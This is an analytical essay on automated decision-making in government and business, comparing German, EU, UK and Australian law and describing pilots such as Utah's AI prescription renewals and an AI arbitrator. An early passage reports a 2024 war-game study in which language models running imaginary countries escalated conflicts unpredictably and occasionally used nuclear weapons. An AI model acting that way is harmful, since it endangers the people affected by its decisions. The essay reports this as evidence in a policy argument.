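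The cost rule for deferral leads to a similar conclusion. When an error would be this serious, the machine should decide alone only if it is no more likely than the person to be wrong. Nobody can show that it meets this condition, because there has never been a war between nuclear powers in which both used nuclear weapons, so there is no record to test it on. Simulations are a weak substitute. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave differently, but a better record in war games wouldn't show how they would behave in a real crisis.

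The argument for automating nuclear retaliation is based on outcomes. An enemy might attack first if it thought it could kill a country's leaders before they gave the order to respond. A machine that was certain to retaliate would remove that temptation. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", for this reason, but by most accounts it still left the final launch to a small crew in a bunker. Governments can also reduce the danger by protecting their communications and naming people to take over if the leaders die.

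Kuflik's periodic oversight isn't enough for a decision like this, because a review after a mistaken launch would come too late. Keeping a person in control of the launch also doesn't guarantee that a person judges whether an attack is under way. A president may have only minutes to decide, with AI systems detecting the missiles, estimating their targets and listing the options. Moor warned in 1979 that people might too readily trust computers that help decide whether to launch missiles.

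## How laws draw the line

Lawmakers have used three main approaches to turn objections like these into rules that an agency or a bank can follow. Germany bars full automation for certain types of decision. The European Union restricts it according to how seriously a decision affects someone. Australia's disability insurance law of 2026 permits it, even for some decisions that call for judgment, as long as the agency follows set safeguards.

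### Germany's bar on automating discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act dates from 2017 and covers administrative acts, which are official decisions that bind someone, such as a permit or a demand for a fee. According to the German text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an agency may issue such an act entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation.

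Discretion (*Ermessen*) concerns what an agency does once the law's conditions are met. If an authority "may" withdraw a permit from someone who breaks its terms, the official can withdraw it, give a warning or do nothing. A margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) concerns whether the conditions are met. German courts normally decide this themselves, but in a few areas they leave most of the assessment to the official, such as an examiner marking an exam. Where neither exists, the law treats only one answer as right, and a court can review the agency's decision in full.

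A program may be unable to find the right answer even when the law allows only one. German trade law requires authorities to stop people from running a business if they are "unreliable", a test much like "fit and proper person". The courts review these decisions in full, so in law the authority has no margin of appreciation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give "prevailing public interest" as another phrase that has a single legal answer but that algorithms can't apply. They regret that the history of section 35a gives no support for extending its bar on automated decisions to such phrases. The section therefore stops a program from choosing between a warning and a small fine, but its wording wouldn't stop one from judging a trader's character if another law allowed it.

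Two kinds of case are borderline. In one, an agency has issued internal rules on how its officials must use their discretion, such as waiving the fee for a first late payment under €50. A program could apply that rule, but it would have to recognise the unusual cases in which officials are supposed to depart from it. In the other, the facts leave only one lawful choice. For example, a law may say that an authority "may" clear a building, but if the roof is about to fall in, the authority must clear it. Automating the decision may then be lawful, but somebody first has to establish that the danger exists.

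Agencies have made little use of section 35a. The main examples are vehicle registration and notices demanding the household fee for public broadcasting. Germany's tax and welfare codes are more loosely worded and allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. That wording is the legal basis for the tax filter, and it can accommodate improvements in technology because it doesn't list what machines may not do.

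Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops both of section 35a's conditions and instead requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for "appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness". It also calls for suitable controls and legal protection when authorities use AI, and the same article contains the duty to offer non-digital advice and hearings. Bavaria's limit on automation therefore depends on how well authorities inspect their own software, whereas a court can apply section 35a's conditions by reading a statute.

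### What the German rule misses

A rule like Germany's section 35a would have addressed the fault in Australia's unemployment payments quite directly. When parliament changed "must" to "may", cancelling a payment became a discretionary decision. Under such a rule, that alone would have made the automatic cancellations unlawful, although somebody would still have had to notice this.

The rule would have done less to prevent Robodebt. Calculating a past overpayment involves no discretion, so a ban on automating discretionary decisions would not have applied. Requiring a law to permit the automation might have forced the scheme's designers to explain their method to parliament, but parliament could still have permitted a bad formula.

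Breaking the rule has limited consequences. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to think that an automated decision without the required legal basis is unlawful but not automatically void, and a court may disregard the fault if it did not affect the result. If the decision also called for discretion, the fault is more serious and could make the decision void. A later law on a particular subject can override section 35a, so the section serves largely as a warning to legislators.

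The biggest gap is that German law places few limits on software that only recommends decisions. Section 35a does not apply if an official approves every recommendation, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many officials would approve recommendations they should reject.

### Article 22 and decisions with serious effects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone credit and rejecting a job application both count. It doesn't matter whether the decision involved discretion or simple arithmetic.

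The right has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

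Much depends on the word "solely". In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to answer for the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the bank could have said that an employee made it, even though the bank couldn't explain the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies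 even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling closes much of the gap that German law leaves for software that recommends decisions, but it also makes the law less clear. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks the ruling may weaken protection, because it is easier to establish whether a person took part than how much the score influenced them. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the scores, or they may be basing their decisions on low incomes and missed payments, which also count against the applicants. An applicant who sees only their own refusal can't tell which of these happened.

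A second ruling, in February 2025, made scores easier to challenge. The case concerned an Austrian who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

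Article 22 has more force than section 35a because regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But whether it applies depends on how a decision was made and how much it matters, and hardly at all on how good the method is. It also treats each decision separately, so it does little about a program that makes a very large number of mistakes, none of which affects anyone significantly.

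### Proposed EU changes and the United Kingdom's rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone with a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would stay. The main practical change is that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, a lender has trouble arguing that automation is "necessary" when a loan officer could do the job. The proposal can't take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

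The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced its rules on automated decisions (Article 22) through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules came into force in February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions by machine on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

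The older restrictions still apply to sensitive data. A British lender that uses only income and payment history can automate refusals fairly freely, while an agency that uses medical records to set disability funding can't. Stricter rules for sensitive data are sensible, though ordinary data can be revealing too. A shopping history, for example, may show that someone is ill.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". This should cover cases where an employee approves results without reading them. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could tighten or loosen the rule without a new Act.

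### Australia's disability insurance bill

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced that bill on 14 May 2026, mainly to slow growth in the scheme's spending. The bill also allowed the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, to have computer programs make decisions or parts of decisions.

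Section 59B(4) let those programs exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form a state of mind. The last of these refers to laws that require an official to be "satisfied" of something before acting.

The bill listed four provisions for automation. One dealt with what goes into participants' existing plans, where the government wanted software to sort supports into groups. The other three dealt with paying claims. The minister could add any other provision of the NDIS Act by legislative instrument, which parliament could reject. If the provision required judgment, the minister had to be satisfied that adding it was appropriate.

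Section 59D removed much of what section 59B(4) seemed to allow. Before a program could make any decision involving judgment, the chief executive had to issue a standard operating procedure listing circumstances in which the judgment must always go a particular way. Those circumstances had to be objective enough for a program to detect. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's account of the bill, describes the procedure as a decision tree. The answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present and always no if E, F, G or H is present, while any other case goes to a person.

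In the memorandum's example, the program approves a claim for assistive technology if the item costs less than a set limit, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. If the limit were A$500, the program would approve a listed shower chair costing A$180 and refer one costing A$520 to an official, who might well approve it too. This is deferral by fixed rules, in which the chief executive, not the program, makes the judgment in advance for every case of the same kind, much as a German agency does when it issues internal rules on discretion.

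Some of the judgments require hardly any discretion. For example, the agency can pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it arrived in time. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, but in practice it means comparing two dates.

### The case against the bill

Brennan and colleagues told a Senate inquiry in May that, as far as they knew, no Australian law had ever expressly authorised machines to exercise discretion. By 2024 Australia had 46 provisions that let a computer make official decisions, but parliament had added them one at a time, without consistent safeguards.

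Brennan and colleagues illustrated their objection with two invented benefits. The first goes to anyone whom a database lists as a citizen, and a program can check this at least as accurately as a clerk. The second goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Simple programs handle this badly because they force people into fixed categories. Brennan and colleagues doubted that more advanced AI could assess individual circumstances with enough nuance either. They wanted the bill to rule out automated discretion in general, with an exception for decisions clearly in the person's favour. Every example they found in the government's original explanation involved rejecting a claim.

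UTS (2026), the university that hosts their institute, compared automating simple decisions to using a calculator for a long sum. It had little objection to this, but pointed out that the bill also allowed automating decisions with no single right answer.

Section 59D partly addresses this by requiring a procedure that confines programs to cases with fixed criteria. But parliament couldn't reject that procedure, although it could reject the minister's instruments. What counts as "objective" also depends on what programs can detect. In 2017 a program could check a price or a date. A language model can now read a therapist's letter and report whether it recommends a powered wheelchair, so an agency could argue that the recommendation is an objective circumstance. Agencies may therefore be able to automate more decisions as models improve, without any change to the law.

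Brennan and colleagues also objected to how the bill handled mistakes. Only the chief executive could override a program's decision. The chief executive couldn't delegate this power to staff and didn't have to consider a participant's request. Suppose programs handled 660,000 claims a day, roughly the agency's total, and wrongly refused one in 1,000. If the chief executive spent ten minutes on each of the 660 mistakes, one day's errors would take 110 hours. In practice, many people would submit a corrected claim or complain to the agency, but overrides still couldn't be the main remedy.

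Brennan and colleagues worried most about a system outside the listed provisions. The government was planning to assess participants' needs with a tool called I-CAN, and staff would no longer be able to change the funding plan it produced, only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson had said I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the interviews. Brennan and colleagues replied that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. The aged-care tool had raised the same problem.

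### The government's reasons

The government's strongest argument was the number of claims. At one minute per claim, checking 660,000 claims a day by hand would take 11,000 hours, or nearly 1,500 people working seven and a half hours each. Programs already helped process many of these claims, and the bill expressly authorized this.

The memorandum from the Parliament of Australia says the minister was given the power to add provisions because the government was being cautious. The government had listed only provisions for which it knew how automation would work from start to finish. It was considering others, such as checks on an applicant's age and residency, but the systems weren't ready. Brennan and colleagues concluded the opposite, that parliament shouldn't authorise automation until the government could show that a system worked.

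The government answered concerns about errors by saying that the chief executive would be legally responsible for whatever a program did, and that people would keep any right they already had to ask a tribunal to reconsider the decision. In addition, the chief executive could override a program's decision and backdate the correction to the day of the mistake, so that the person lost nothing. Section 59B(6) also dealt with a fear that the chief executive, as the official decision-maker, would be barred from reviewing a program's decisions internally.

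These answers are fairly convincing for claims and payments, where the rules are clear and people can quickly correct a mistake. They are less convincing for provisions a minister might add later. People have no right to a tribunal review of some NDIS decisions, and the bill did not create one.

### What parliament changed

On 1 July the House of Representatives amended the bill. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists one change on automation, a requirement to publish certain details at least seven days in advance. According to the revised memorandum, the chief executive must publish each proposed standard operating procedure before making it. That gives disability groups a chance to spot a bad rule, but the amendment doesn't require the agency to invite or respond to comments, and a week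 is a short time to test a decision tree.

It did little to satisfy critics. AFDO's *Securing the NDIS for Future Generations Bill* (2026), a 17 July submission from a federation of disability organisations, noted that everyone who appeared at the inquiry's public hearings had opposed the bill in its current form. Their objections covered the whole bill, including cuts to funding, so this doesn't measure opposition to automation alone.

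The Senate made further changes on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), mentions none to the automation provisions, so section 59B(4) appears to be unchanged. Parliament passed the bill the next day (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026).

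Two of the Senate's changes matter here even though neither mentions computers. Before recovering a debt, the agency must now tell the person that the debt exists and why, give a participant 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to go ahead. This applies whether a person or a computer calculated the debt, so it would catch some errors that a rule about automation might miss. The other change treats a participant's request for a new assessment as refused if the agency hasn't decided within 90 days, even if nobody has considered the case. The participant can then seek a review, but the safeguards for automated decisions don't apply because no computer is involved.

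### How strong the safeguards are

Under the Act, the chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do. These steps might include legal checks, testing and audits, and the minister can make particular steps compulsory. This duty addresses Robodebt's central fault more directly than the German or EU rule does, because a legal check should test whether the formula calculates what the law requires.

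But neglecting this duty doesn't by itself invalidate the program's decisions. The government argued that thousands of payments would otherwise be in doubt every day. A court can still strike down a decision that was unlawful on other grounds, so the clause doesn't protect a wrong formula, though it removes one way of holding the agency to its promise to test.

The duties to inform people have similar limits. If the law already requires a notice, the notice must mention that a computer made the decision, but leaving this out doesn't affect the decision. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of decisions that programs got wrong and those that the chief executive replaced. The report doesn't have to include numbers, and without them nobody outside the agency can calculate an error rate.

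The Act's biggest gap, like Germany's, concerns software that only assists an official. According to a note to section 59B, such software generally needs no special authority. If the agency treats I-CAN's output as an input to an official's decision, the safeguards may not apply, even though that output would largely determine a participant's funding. The new planning system is due to begin on 1 April 2027.

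### The drafting office's guidance

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, updated its *Instructor Guidance Note* in March 2026. The note sets out what agencies should consider before asking for a law on automated decisions. It separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that call for judgment, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts or should get a licence.

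The guidance tells agencies to seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating judgment, but doesn't forbid it. It warns that Senate committees will ask whether a system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that officials should make on the merits of each case. It also says that a natural person, usually a minister or senior official, must have ultimate responsibility.

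The NDIS law follows this last point by naming the chief executive. But its standard operating procedure uses the kind of fixed criteria that the guidance warns about. Whether they are too inflexible depends on how narrowly the chief executive writes them. Approving cheap items from a list does little harm, even in an unusual case. A rule that always refuses a certain item could hurt the rare person who needs it, unless the procedure sends unusual cases to an official.

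### A bill for the whole government

The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended one legal framework for automated decisions across government. On 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS law passed, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create one. It is called the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

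Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions and would give people a fast right of review. High-risk decisions would also require human oversight and the power to override the machine. This combines the EU's approach of basing rules on how much is at stake with Australia's approach of allowing automation under safeguards. The bill would cover aged care, disability support and unemployment payments under one standard, so a person's protection wouldn't depend on which agency's law had good safeguards.

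Officials' overrides can correct errors or introduce them, so the bill would be stronger if it also required agencies to measure which happens more often.

The government is unlikely to support it. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the Attorney-General's Department says it is still consulting on its own framework, although it had already held consultations in 2024 and early 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* lists that framework among five government priorities for AI safety.

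### Five decisions under three laws

These laws cover different countries and organisations, but applying each design to the same invented decisions by a disability agency shows where they differ.

| Decision | Germany's section 35a | EU's Article 22 | Australia's NDIS law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program refuses a claim because the plan has run out of money | Allowed if a law permits it | Restricted if the effect is serious | Allowed |
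| A program approves equipment that the agency "may" fund | Barred, except perhaps in borderline cases | Restricted if the effect is serious | Allowed under a published procedure, once the provision is listed |
| A program decides whether someone is "reliable", a test that courts review in full | Not barred by the wording, but a law must permit it | Restricted if the effect is serious | Allowed only where fixed, objective criteria settle the answer |
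| An official signs off a funding level and can't change it | Probably not covered | Probably covered since SCHUFA | May count as mere assistance |
| A program applies the wrong formula to a simple calculation | Not addressed | Mostly not addressed | Duty to take reasonable steps to prevent it |

The German rule is the easiest to apply, because a lawyer can often tell from the statute whether a decision involves discretion. But discretion is a legal category and a poor guide to how hard a decision is, so the rule can prevent the automation of a harmless approval while allowing it for a hard judgment about character.

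Article 22 best handles cases where an official can't change the result, because its test is who or what really determined the outcome. Proving this takes evidence about how the organisation works, which the person affected rarely has.

Of the three laws, only the Australian one is meant to separate easy cases from hard ones within a single type of decision. It relies on the agency to write the criteria, test the program and report its own mistakes. An agency that did all this well could safely automate a great deal. But Services Australia and the employment department also had business rules and tests, and they kept cancelling people's payments unlawfully for more than two years.

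## Dividing a decision and choosing which parts to automate

Few decisions involve only one kind of work, but most of these laws treat a decision as a single thing that a machine either may or may not make. An official who handles a claim for disability support, for example, has to confirm who the applicant is, which is close to clerical work, and judge how much help the applicant needs, which may take a long conversation. An agency can automate the identity check and leave the judgment about need to a person, as long as it can separate the two.

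### Semi-structured processes

In *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) studied this kind of division, mainly in aircraft and other systems that people and computers run together. They called a process structured if someone can reduce it to well-defined rules, and unstructured otherwise. A semi-structured process contains both kinds, joined in a way the designer understands. For example, a pilot chooses a new heading for reasons nobody could fully write down, and the autopilot then follows fixed rules to hold it.

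These terms describe how somebody decides, whereas Gorry and Scott Morton's terms described the problem. A pilot working through a checklist follows a structured process, while a neural network follows an unstructured one, because its designers never write down the rules it ends up with. So knowing that part of a decision is structured doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should do it.

A designer who specifies part of a decision settles in advance every case that part will handle, while leaving it unspecified lets someone decide each case when it comes up. Leaving it unspecified gives the designer less control but more flexibility, which Kaliardos and Hansman thought was often worthwhile. A rule can use only the information its designer listed, so it can't account for surprises. It may also depend on words that are clear in some places but ambiguous in others. For example, "turn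 left" is clear on a grid of streets but ambiguous where two roads fork to the left.

Specifying too much can also settle a conflict between aims without anyone noticing, as can happen when a formula for allocating donated kidneys gives a fixed weight to waiting time. Similarly, a programmer who sets how much extra fuel an aircraft's guidance system should burn to save an hour has set it for every flight, including one with a sick passenger on board.

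Dividing a decision has drawbacks. The best method for each part may not be best for the whole, because each part works without regard to the others. The division also changes what information people see. An official who used to read three medical letters may now get one score that a program computed from them.

Designers had already tried several formulas for dividing work between people and machines. One was to list what each does better. Another was to automate everything possible and leave the rest to people, who often ended up bored from watching a machine. Kaliardos and Hansman concluded that such formulas rarely worked and left the choice to the designer's judgment. Their account of machines is now dated. The neural networks of 1999 needed training examples for each narrow task, while a language model can read a kind of letter it has never seen. Machines can therefore do much more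 unstructured work now, but a designer still has to choose which of that work to automate.

### A disability claim in five parts

Suppose an agency pays for help at home, and a woman with multiple sclerosis applies. The agency must establish who she is and whether she has lived in the country for five of the past ten years. It must then decide whether the medical evidence shows a lasting disability, how many hours of help she needs each week, and how much that help will cost. Six questions help show which of these parts a machine could do.

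| | Identity | Residence | Medical evidence | Need | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule settled? | Yes | Mostly, except for long absences | Partly | No | Yes |
| Are the data complete? | Usually | Some gaps in travel and tax records | Often not | No, she and her family know much of it | Yes, once need is settled |
| Is the standard clear? | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since "lasting" calls for a forecast | No | Yes |
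| Can someone check the result? | Yes, against documents | Yes, if the records exist | Only with another doctor's opinion | Only with another person's judgment | Yes, by recalculating |
| Can the agency reverse an error? | Yes, if it acts quickly | Partly, because she may go months without help | Partly, for the same reason | Partly, because back pay can't replace missed care | Mostly, with back pay |
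| Should she get a hearing? | If the check fails | Before a refusal | Before a refusal | Yes | Only to correct the inputs |

A program can calculate the amount and confirm the identity of most applicants. It can also accept clear cases of residence, but it should pass the others to an official, because a wrong refusal ends the claim before anyone has considered her illness. (The cost rule for deferral gives the same answer, since a wrong refusal costs much more than a few minutes of an official's time.)

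The review of the medical evidence can be divided further. A program can check that the required reports have arrived, and a language model can find the passages about how the illness is likely to progress. A doctor should decide whether those passages show a lasting disability, at least until the agency has tested how well the model does this. A person should assess the applicant's need after talking to her, perhaps with the help of a model's summary of the file.

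Automating three of the five parts of a decision can save much less than three-fifths of the time. Suppose an official spends 10 minutes on identity, 15 on residence, 30 on the medical evidence, 90 on need and 15 on the amount. Automating identity, residence and the amount would save at most 40 of the 160 minutes, or a quarter. If 4% of identity checks and 10% of residence checks still go to an official, the average saving falls to about 38 minutes. Assessing need takes most of the time and is the hardest part to automate, so an agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to automate that too.

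Small errors also add up. If each of the five parts is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right in only about 90% of claims (0.98⁵). A later part can work perfectly and still give a wrong result because of an earlier error. If the woman needs 18 hours of help a week at $40 an hour, she should get $37,440 a year. If the assessor records 14 hours, the program correctly calculates $29,120, and she gets $8,320 too little.

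The parts may be less separate than they appear in the table. Suppose travel records show that the woman spent eight months abroad, which leaves her just short of five years' residence. A hospital letter in her medical file explains that she fell ill on holiday and couldn't travel home, and the law disregards such absences. An official reading the whole file would probably notice this, but a program that checks only travel records would miss it. The designer could give the residence program access to the letter, but would first have to realise that medical evidence can matter to residence.

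### Three schemes for choosing

Several published schemes offer simpler ways to choose what to automate. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, classifies decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision is more ambiguous when the data determine the answer less clearly, and riskier when a wrong choice would do more damage. High-risk decisions are also often harder to reverse.

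| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Automate, while a person watches for patterns | Automate within set limits, while people handle exceptions |
| **High ambiguity** | Let AI produce ideas and people evaluate them | Let AI gather and analyse information, and people lead |

The briefing's main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents. Its managers decided they must never get a price wrong for a customer, then used that rule to choose which customer requests agents could handle alone. MIT CISR also separates framing a decision, acting on it and learning from the result, and gives every automated decision a human owner.

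In *Automated decision-making*, Ivanov (2022) compares keeping people "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". In common usage, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop takes no part. Ivanov recommends leaving people out when decisions are quick, standardised and frequent, the context is well defined and a mistake does little harm. He says complex decisions with uncertain outcomes and significant ethical issues need a person in or on the loop. He would have people make decisions that require high transparency.

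That last recommendation is doubtful, because a published formula can be more transparent than a person, as the experiment with judges who never mentioned sympathy suggests. The recommendation makes more sense for machines whose workings nobody can explain.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to most federal departments. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, which avoids a gap in the German and Australian laws. A department answers a long questionnaire about its planned system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I systems have little effect on people's rights, health or finances, and any effect is brief and reversible. Level IV systems have very serious, irreversible effects. A system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels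 III and IV.

Under all three schemes, a program could handle a routine identity check, but a person would stay involved in assessing need. The schemes differ on residence, where the rule is fairly clear but a wrong refusal is serious. MIT CISR would allow automation within limits. Ivanov reserves full automation for decisions where mistakes do little harm, so he would probably want a person involved. Under the Canadian directive, the answer depends on whether the department rates the impact of a wrong refusal as moderate or high.

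MIT CISR's definition of risk also needs changing for public agencies. It covers financial, operational and reputational damage, which for a company mostly means damage to the company itself. When an agency wrongly refuses a disability claim, it saves money, and the applicant bears nearly all the harm. A case can also look unambiguous only because the file lacks a fact that would complicate it. This is why Robodebt's annual income figures seemed to give a definite answer.

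There is little evidence that any of these schemes leads to better decisions. MIT CISR built its matrix from about 30 interviews with executives at nine companies and reports no test of it. Its figures for One New Zealand, such as a 60% cut in the time it takes to select customers for a marketing campaign, measure speed. Ivanov's paper is conceptual. The Canadian government has used its directive for years and revised it, but use and revision don't show whether it works better than another way of choosing. To test the schemes, several teams could use each one to divide the same set of old claims, and researchers could then compare the errors, costs and complaints that each division would have produced.

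### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic handle one narrow medical decision, whether to renew an existing prescription. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but a state programme can waive rules for AI companies during a trial.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose. It may renew only the 192 drugs on an approved list, which includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression but excludes controlled substances.

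The process has several steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares this with Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the network shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The system asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
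4. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers the case to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system approved the renewal and can send it to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

Human review decreases in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review each decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

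Seven months into the trial, doctors were still checking everything, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these. For every 1,000 requests, that means:

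| AI's recommendation | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

When the first doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. This figure makes the system look better than it should, because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. If they had also reviewed the 91% that the first doctor approved and objected to one in twenty of those, only about 86% of renewals would have satisfied both doctors.

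The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask something important. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another and that most disagreements involved mild risks.

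About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about rare harms, because doctors were checking every renewal. The first phase also has only 250 patients. If the AI made a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in that phase (0.999²⁵⁰) and a 29% chance of seeing none among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases.

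The state also had no robust evidence of benefits at that point, because it had left most measurements of them for later phases. Benefits are plausible, since many people in Utah have no regular doctor and patients who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. A fair comparison would therefore include what happens to patients who can't get a renewal in time.

Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more of the cases in which doctors found it too cautious. The change might help some of the 87 patients in the table, but it could also lead the system to approve some of the 193 cases that doctors agreed they should see.

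### An AI arbitrator for documents-only disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that settles disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes that both sides had agreed to settle on documents alone, without witnesses or a hearing. Both sides must also agree to use the AI.

The AI reads the documents and summarises each side's case, and the parties can correct the summary. The AI then analyses the claims and drafts a decision with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The arbitrator has full power to reject the AI's draft, unlike the assessors who use Australia's aged-care tool.

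These limits remove some of the usual obstacles. Nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying, and the parties can supply missing facts when they correct the summary. Their consent also partly answers the objection that people deserve to have a person hear them. But limiting the evidence to documents doesn't make the standard clear, since a contract may require only that a builder work in a "workmanlike manner".

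The association expected the system to make disputes cheaper and quicker to settle, but neither would show whether its decisions are good. To find out, the association could have some arbitrators decide cases with the AI's draft and others decide the same cases without it. If those who saw the draft nearly always agreed with it, while the others often reached different results, the AI would in effect be deciding many of the cases. Mistakes also matter more in arbitration than in an ordinary trial, because US courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for getting the law or the facts wrong.

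### Judgment hidden in the division

Critics can object that dividing a decision doesn't remove the difficult judgment and may only move it to whoever chooses how to divide the decision, and that fewer people will notice it there. Meyer (2024) points out that decision software involves a series of largely unspecified human decisions, from which decisions to use it for to how an organisation acts on the output.

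In Utah, for example, someone had to decide which drugs were safe to list, even though renewing a listed drug can look like routine work. In May the state considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's full medical record, which can include test results and new diagnoses that prescription records lack. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended encouraging patients to share the full record but not requiring it, partly because the list already excluded the drugs for which the record would matter most.

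The same memorandum casts doubt on that reasoning. It describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and having doctors regularly see patients who take certain blood thinners. The list had passed a review by several doctors and pharmacists before the trial began.

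The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that board members called on the state to halt the programme, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. Doctors could therefore check individual renewals but have too little say over which renewals counted as routine.

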